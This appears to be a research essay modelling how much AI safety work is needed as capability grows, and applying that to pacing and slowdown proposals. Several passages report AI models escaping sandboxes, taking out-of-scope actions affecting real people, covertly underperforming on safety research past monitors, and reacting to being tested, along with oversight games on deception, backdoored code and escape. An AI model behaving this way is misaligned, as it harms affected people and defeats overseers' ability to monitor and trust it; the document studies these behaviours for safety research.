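People may eventually rely on trusted AI systems to supervise more capable ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how well this works in four games between an overseer and a model trying to defeat it. They gave each model an Elo rating, the system used in chess, for its skill in each role. If EG is the overseer's rating and EH its opponent's,

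chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((EH − EG) / 400))

They then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. In the table, the overseen model's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's, which means the overseen model would win about 91% of the votes between them.

| Game | The overseer's task | Whose skill rises faster with general capability | Overseer's success |
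|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the one deceiver in a group | The overseer's | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | The overseer's | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | The overseen model's | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulation | The overseer's | 9.4% |

The 51.7% for Debate is barely above the 50% expected from guessing. In all four games, success generally falls as the gap grows.

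Engels and colleagues calculated these rates for a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. More steps make the gap between each model and its supervisor smaller, but every step has to succeed, so four steps that each have a 90% chance of success have a 66% chance overall. The rates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

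The fitted lines also nearly give a requirement curve. Suppose that for each point of general rating, an overseer gains mG points in a game and the model it oversees gains mH. When the overseen model gains one general point, the overseer must gain mH/mG general points to keep the same chance of winning. Ratings are logarithmic, so if capability is defined as 10^(rating/400), the overseer's required capability grows as the overseen model's capability raised to the power mH/mG. This exponent is above one in Backdoor Code and below one in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. It is near zero in Debate and Wargames because stronger models were hardly better at defeating the overseer.

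This exponent describes how capable the overseer must be. It equals q only if the work needed to produce a trustworthy overseer is proportional to the overseer's capability, which nobody has tested. The result for Backdoor Code may also exaggerate the problem. Stronger models won more often because more of their altered programs worked as intended, but the flaws in working programs were no harder to spot.

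The games are much simpler than real oversight. The models deceived only because the researchers told them to, many of the flaws were obvious to people, and playing an escaping AI in a story is different from escaping. Still, the results fit a 2024 finding, summarised in *The Oversight Game* (2025), that weak models can judge stronger ones in some circumstances but not when the capability gap is too large.

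UK AISI tested a more specific kind of oversight, monitors meant to detect sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). With small models, monitors that read the output and written reasoning became less accurate as tasks got harder, while monitors of internal activity worked well at every level of difficulty. With a larger model on a more complex task involving tool use, both kinds became less accurate. One possible reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, and these are difficult to tell from deliberate ones. Because the larger model also had a harder task, the test doesn't show how much of the decline was due to the model's capability.

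A constant failure rate, like a constant hazard rate, is too lenient a standard if developers have to repeat the oversight process at regular intervals and any failure is permanent. Engels and colleagues also consider this case. With a 5% chance of failure in each round, the chance of losing control would reach 50% within about 14 rounds. Making failures rarer over time takes more safety work than the ideal experiment would measure.

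### Behaviour from one model to the next

Comparing successive models shows whether developers are keeping up with the safety work required. In November 2026, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment for running AI safely. Help Net Security reported that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

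The rate fell to about a thirteenth of its earlier level as capability rose, so this failure did not become unmanageable. But we cannot calculate q from this comparison without knowing how much work went into the change. The test may also be less reliable for newer models, which more often detect that they are being tested.

Anthropic examines a model's internal activity to judge whether the model treats a situation as a test and lets that affect an important choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports how common this awareness is but not how much it changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. In 96% of cases in a separate test by UK AISI, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that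 it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that awareness of being tested prevented every escape in the sandbox scenarios where it occurred. If it occurred in 43% of them, the escape rate in the others would be 5.4%, still far below 39%. If it occurred in 96%, the rate in the remaining 4% would be 78%. The 43% and 96% figures come from other tests, and a model that suspects a test may behave no differently. But the improvement is convincing only if awareness has a fairly small effect.

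Results are harder to dismiss when a test has real consequences, but such tests are harder to repeat. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a cybersecurity exercise in which Mythos 5 had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the exercise that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. Repeating the exercise with Mythos 5.2 would be a useful comparison, but UK AISI no longer allows internet access by default in these tests.

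A model can also improve on one measure and get worse on another. Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates in the sandbox test. But when Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in released products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A single failure rate, as in the ideal experiment, would not capture both results.

Some failures appear only when models gain a new ability. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests, improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. This looks like a sudden increase in the safety work required, although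 OpenAI doesn't say how much work the new measures took.

Good behaviour so far may also owe more to limited capability than to safety work. The *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment poses little risk, first because Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm unnoticed. METR reviewed the report in October, and its best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. The *Risk Report* also acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

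If METR is right, the absence of a catastrophe shows only that the requirement is still low at today's level of capability. After the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

More capable models may also do less useful safety work than their ability suggests. By late 2025, UK AISI had searched more than 2,700 transcripts for reasoning about deliberate underperformance and found no examples. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had shown almost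 no gap. OpenAI's monitors missed most of GPT-6 Astra's covert underperformance.

OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about the work and thought that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks. The gap may therefore be smaller or absent in ordinary safety research. OpenAI also found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not establish exactly why. On tasks like these, a laboratory would need about 1.6 times as many hours from Astra to get the output it would expect from the model's performance on capabilities research. If it counted hours without checking results, it would overestimate its safety effort by about 60%.

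## Which decisions reverse when the assumption changes?

Most choices about AI safety change safety effort, S, capability, C, or both. Under the power-law requirement, the ratio of work done to work required is

S / (R1 × C^q)

Nobody knows R1, but whatever it is, a decision that raises this ratio can only improve the odds, and one that lowers it can only worsen them. For small changes, the ratio rises if

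percentage gain in S > q × percentage gain in C

This rule compares the world on the same date with and without the decision. Some decisions affect the date when AI reaches a dangerous level but not how capable it eventually becomes. C is then the same either way, and whether the decision helps depends on how much safety work people finish before AI reaches that level.

### Growing the whole field

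Suppose investment in AI grows tenfold and safety's share stays the same. If we measure capability by the effort invested in it, S and C both grow tenfold, so the ratio changes by a factor of 10^(1−q). The ratio rises tenfold if q is zero, stays the same if q is one and falls to a tenth if q is two. Aschenbrenner's growth model has the same three cases, with ε/β in place of q.

Someone who gives success a 50% chance before the boom, and whose belief about R1 is bell-shaped with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, should give it an 84% chance after the boom if q is zero, 50% if q is one and 16% if q is two. Anyone who welcomes an AI boom because safety teams will grow along with everything else is assuming that q is below one.

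If the danger lies at a single capability level that AI will reach anyway, the boom only brings the date forward. The field will have done the same amount of safety work by then, whatever q is. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that legislation, public deliberation and institutions can't speed up at will, so these protections would fall behind.

### Safety work that also advances capability

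A project that devotes a fraction f of its effort to safety, in a world that devotes a fraction w, raises S in proportion to f/w and C in proportion to (1 − f)/(1 − w). The project breaks even when the first equals q times the second, which gives

f = q × w / (1 − w + q × w)

Carey's original rule is the case where q is one and f equals w.

| Safety's share of the world's effort | Break-even share, q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
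|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 3% | 6% |
| 30% | 0% | 30% | 46% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% | 57% |

While safety gets only 3% of effort, the exponent q hardly matters for a project that is half safety and half capability. Capability spillover cancels about 3% of the project's benefit if q is one and 6% if q is two, and the project does harm only if q is above 32. If safety instead gets 40% of effort, the same project helps if q is one and does harm if q is two. This reversal matters most if, as critics of Carey's rule suggest, the futures that could go either way are those where safety gets a large share of effort.

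If the danger lies at a fixed capability level, the zeros in the table apply only when spillovers don't make AI reach that level sooner. When they do, everyone else does less safety work before AI gets there. In the 3% world, each unit of added capability work reduces other people's safety work by about 0.03 units. The break-even share is then 3% for every q, including zero, so even someone who believes in a fixed requirement can't ignore spillovers.

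### Holding capability down

Suppose a regulator keeps capability 10% lower than it would otherwise be on a given date, without reducing safety effort. The ratio rises by a factor of 1/0.9^q. This has no effect if q is zero, the same effect as 11% more safety effort if q is one, and the same effect as 23% more if q is two.

Those percentages apply to very different totals. If there are 97 units of capability work and 3 of safety work, the 10% cut removes 9.7 units, but 11% more safety work adds only a third of a unit. Preventing one unit of capability work is therefore worth about 1/29 of a unit of safety work if q is one and 1/14 if q is two. A philanthropist who can buy only hours of work should hire safety researchers in both cases. A government doesn't have to pay for the work it forbids, so a cap may still be its cheapest option.

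Under a step requirement, a 10% cut in AI capability saves no safety work in the middle of a tier, but it saves a whole block of work if it keeps AI just below the next tier.

### What a slowdown buys

Unlike a permanent cap, a slowdown lets AI reach the dangerous level eventually. The delay therefore helps only if people continue safety work in the meantime.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use this to argue against racing. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next replaces it, so they know less about safety at every capability level. Racing also wastes research on evaluating risk, because discovering that a system is dangerous does little good if nobody can stop its release.

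They also describe the opposing view, that safety progress comes mostly from frontier progress. On this view, stronger models exhibit the behaviour researchers need to study and can do some of the research. If so, slowing capability progress also slows safety progress.

But speed can do harm even if safety research needs strong models. Suppose the latest models make safety researchers three times as productive. A race that doubles the speed of development still halves the months they spend with those models, and so halves what they learn. Speed is harmless only for knowledge that arrives with each new model, however soon the next one follows. If 60% of safety knowledge depends on time and 40% arrives with each new model, the field learns 30% less when the speed doubles.

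Published work suggests that most safety research can proceed without the newest systems. In an analysis of 477 papers and posts from 2019 to 2025, a language model judged how much each central result depended on frontier capabilities. Only 2.7% required them, stronger models helped with another 33%, and the remaining 64% used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3% required frontier capabilities. But a result established on a weak model may not hold for a strong one, so these figures don't measure how much of the research that could continue during a slowdown would be useful later.

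In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, acknowledges the merit of the frontier-dependent view but still wants to slow down. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone, and compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He thinks today's models offer almost endless material to study. On this account, the case for slowing down became strong only after capability reached a certain level, as one would expect if research on earlier tiers of models transfers poorly to later ones.

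### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take pacing to mean moderating how soon developers reach a specified capability level. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows how pacing would work, so supporters and opponents can argue about different policies.

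Amodei's September plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Training would continue. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk. In November, he also proposed limiting how fast AI improves AI by having companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to build later ones.

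Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports the AI Futures Project's estimates of how much delay such measures would cause. The table converts the delays into safety work using invented assumptions: the field will have done 10,000 researcher-years of safety work by the time AI can fully automate AI research, it adds 5,000 a year, and each doubling of the total raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points.

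| Measure | Delay | Extra safety work | Gain in chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | 2–3 days | 0.3% | 0.05 points |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | 2 weeks | 2% | 0.3 points |
| Wait 60–90 days | 2 months | 8% | 1.2 points |
| Amodei's "extra year or two" | 1–2 years | 50–100% | 6–10 points |
| A ten-year slowdown | 10 years | 500% | 26 points |

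The first three delays are Lifland's medians. He regards them as very uncertain and thinks the first is slightly too low. The waiting periods would have to apply throughout the rapid phase of AI progress. The last column doesn't depend on q, since AI reaches the same level in every row. That column counts only human researchers. If AI does most safety research by the end, a month gained then is worth far more than a month gained now.

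Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the US lead over China, so it probably requires an international deal. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a deal. He and Amodei disagree about how much work the dangerous level requires, and both positions are compatible with any value of q. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that good choices can make the risks very small.

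One person can sometimes add more safety research by delaying AI slightly than by doing the research. Someone who would do ten years of safety research before AI becomes dangerous adds ten researcher-years. With 5,000 people in the field, a campaigner who delayed AI by a single day would add nearly 14. Campaigning is the better choice on this measure only if the campaigner has a realistic chance of causing any delay. Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this choice in *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* and ended up much closer to agreement than they began.

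### Can the time be lost again?

A slowdown can fail to delay dangerous AI if faster progress follows it. If a company pauses for a year while chips and ideas accumulate, then makes two years' progress in the next year, it reaches the dangerous level on the original date and has less time for each of the later models than it would have had without the pause. Carlsmith lists such "overhangs" among the ways restraint could do harm, and Leicht calls it a blunder to halt progress and resume it from a worse position.

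Carlsmith also warns that the most extreme shutdown proposals can block the alignment research that restraint is supposed to make time for. Other designs avoid this. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause in which one company stops capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, would slow AI research and development, for example by capping its compute, while companies keep deploying AI.

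Delay also prolongs exposure to any existing danger. If today's systems carry a hazard rate of 1% a year and the total hazard still to come is 0.5, an extra year reduces the total hazard only if the safety work done in it removes more than 2% of that later hazard. That threshold isn't high, but a year of useless safety work would increase the total hazard.

Another objection to a pause is that AI development might never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress depends on investment momentum, so a pause would probably cause an AI winter, and that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. This objection reverses the decision to pause because of the value of what AI could bring, so no value of the growth exponent can settle it.

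Supporters of a slowdown disagree about when it should happen. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, describes a plan that the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep as an option. Under this plan, safety-minded companies widen their lead, stop when AI is about to become dangerous, put all their effort into safety and release an aligned system just before their rivals catch up. The plan makes most sense under a step requirement, where work on the new tier's systems counts for much more than earlier work. It also needs a lead that lasts and a boundary that people can recognize in advance. Buterin objects that accelerating because "we are the good guys" is a rule that would make the world worse if everyone followed it. Carlsmith's practical version of this objection is that a lead may provide little extra time if everybody races to get one.

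Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, has a similar worry about rules that halt a company only when it can't show that its model is safe. The company may not find out how well it can stop until it has to, like a driver who first tests the brakes at the edge of a cliff. Westover adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, so commercial pressure would probably decide whether doubtful cases were accepted. Stopping late does little harm if the safety work required rises slowly and smoothly with capability, but it could be fatal if the requirement is about to jump sharply.

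Whether restraint is rational also depends on what rivals do. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the other does, and 10% if neither rushes. You have reason to race if the other country is racing, but if it is waiting, racing adds 40 percentage points of risk, so both may prefer to wait. Parrack thinks the US can go slower because its real advantage over China is having about nine times the AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. However, China may not see the offer as restraint. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the AI industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

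### Early work or late work

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt argued that, all else being equal, people should do safety work early and aim it at risks that might arrive early. Many people will be able to work on the risks of later decades, but only those working now can work on the risks of AI that arrives soon. Both of his scenarios concern roughly human-level AI, so C is the same in both and q cancels out of the comparison.

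If little of today's research transfers to the next capability tier, work aimed at AI that arrives soon looks better relative to work aimed at AI that arrives late. But doing research now looks worse relative to saving the money for research on the later systems.

Suppose a funder can buy 25% more research by waiting, but that research would come too late to help if AI arrives soon. Suppose also that the value of a unit of research is inversely proportional to the total the field will do. Funding research early is then better if the chance that AI arrives soon is above the figure in the table.

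| Total work by late arrival, compared with early arrival | All early work transfers | 20% transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 2% | 10% |
| 1.4 times as much | 15% | 43% |

The Oxford researchers' median odds that AI would arrive early, within 20 years of 2015, were 0.22 to 1, or 18%. If the late scenario has ten times as much work, their median estimate, early research is the better choice even if only 20% of it transfers. If it has 1.4 times as much, their lowest estimate, early research is better if everything transfers but not if only 20% does. Losing knowledge gradually has the same effect as losing it in a single step. The case for early work is stronger for researchers who expect artificial general intelligence within ten years, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report many now do.

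Low transfer also changes which early work to fund. Cotton-Barratt cites Toby Ord's view that the near term favours setting the field's direction and helping it grow, with direct research coming later. Trained researchers can switch to the next tier's methods when the current ones stop working. Even a short-lived method may be worth having, though. In *Why I support prosaic alignment*, Halberstadt (2026) doesn't expect today's techniques to work on a true superintelligence, but values them because they could keep AI safe enough for people to trust it with solving the harder problem.

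### Decisions against assumptions

The table assumes that 3% of effort goes to safety and that safety work reduces risk at least somewhat. "Same date" means the decision changes how capable AI is on a given date, and "same level" means the decision changes only when AI reaches a dangerous level. A decision holds under all the assumptions if it never changes from helping to harming.

| Decision | Fixed (q = 0) | Proportional (q = 1) | Faster-growing (q = 2) | Stepped | Lag-dependent | Holds under all? |
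|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add safety work with no spillover | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps, most on the next tier's methods | Helps | **Yes** |
| Expand safety and capability together (same date) | Helps | No effect | Harms | Can harm at a boundary | Depends on q | No |
| Back a project that is 50% safety (same date) | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps unless it brings a boundary too close | Helps unless q is very high | Nearly |
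| Back a project that is 4% safety (same date) | Helps | Helps | Harms | Can harm near a boundary | Depends on q | No |
| Keep capability 10% lower (same date) | No effect | Worth 11% more safety work | Worth 23% more | Helps only if AI stays below a boundary | Helps if q is above zero | **Yes**, though it may achieve nothing |
| Slow down while safety work continues (same level) | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps, most just after a boundary | Helps if the work removes more danger than the delay adds | **Yes**, on that condition |
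| Slow down while safety work stops (same level) | No gain | No gain | No gain | No gain | Harms | **Yes**: it never helps |
| Fund research now instead of saving the money | Early work keeps its value | Keeps its value | Keeps its value | Loses value at each boundary | Loses value if knowledge goes out of date | No |
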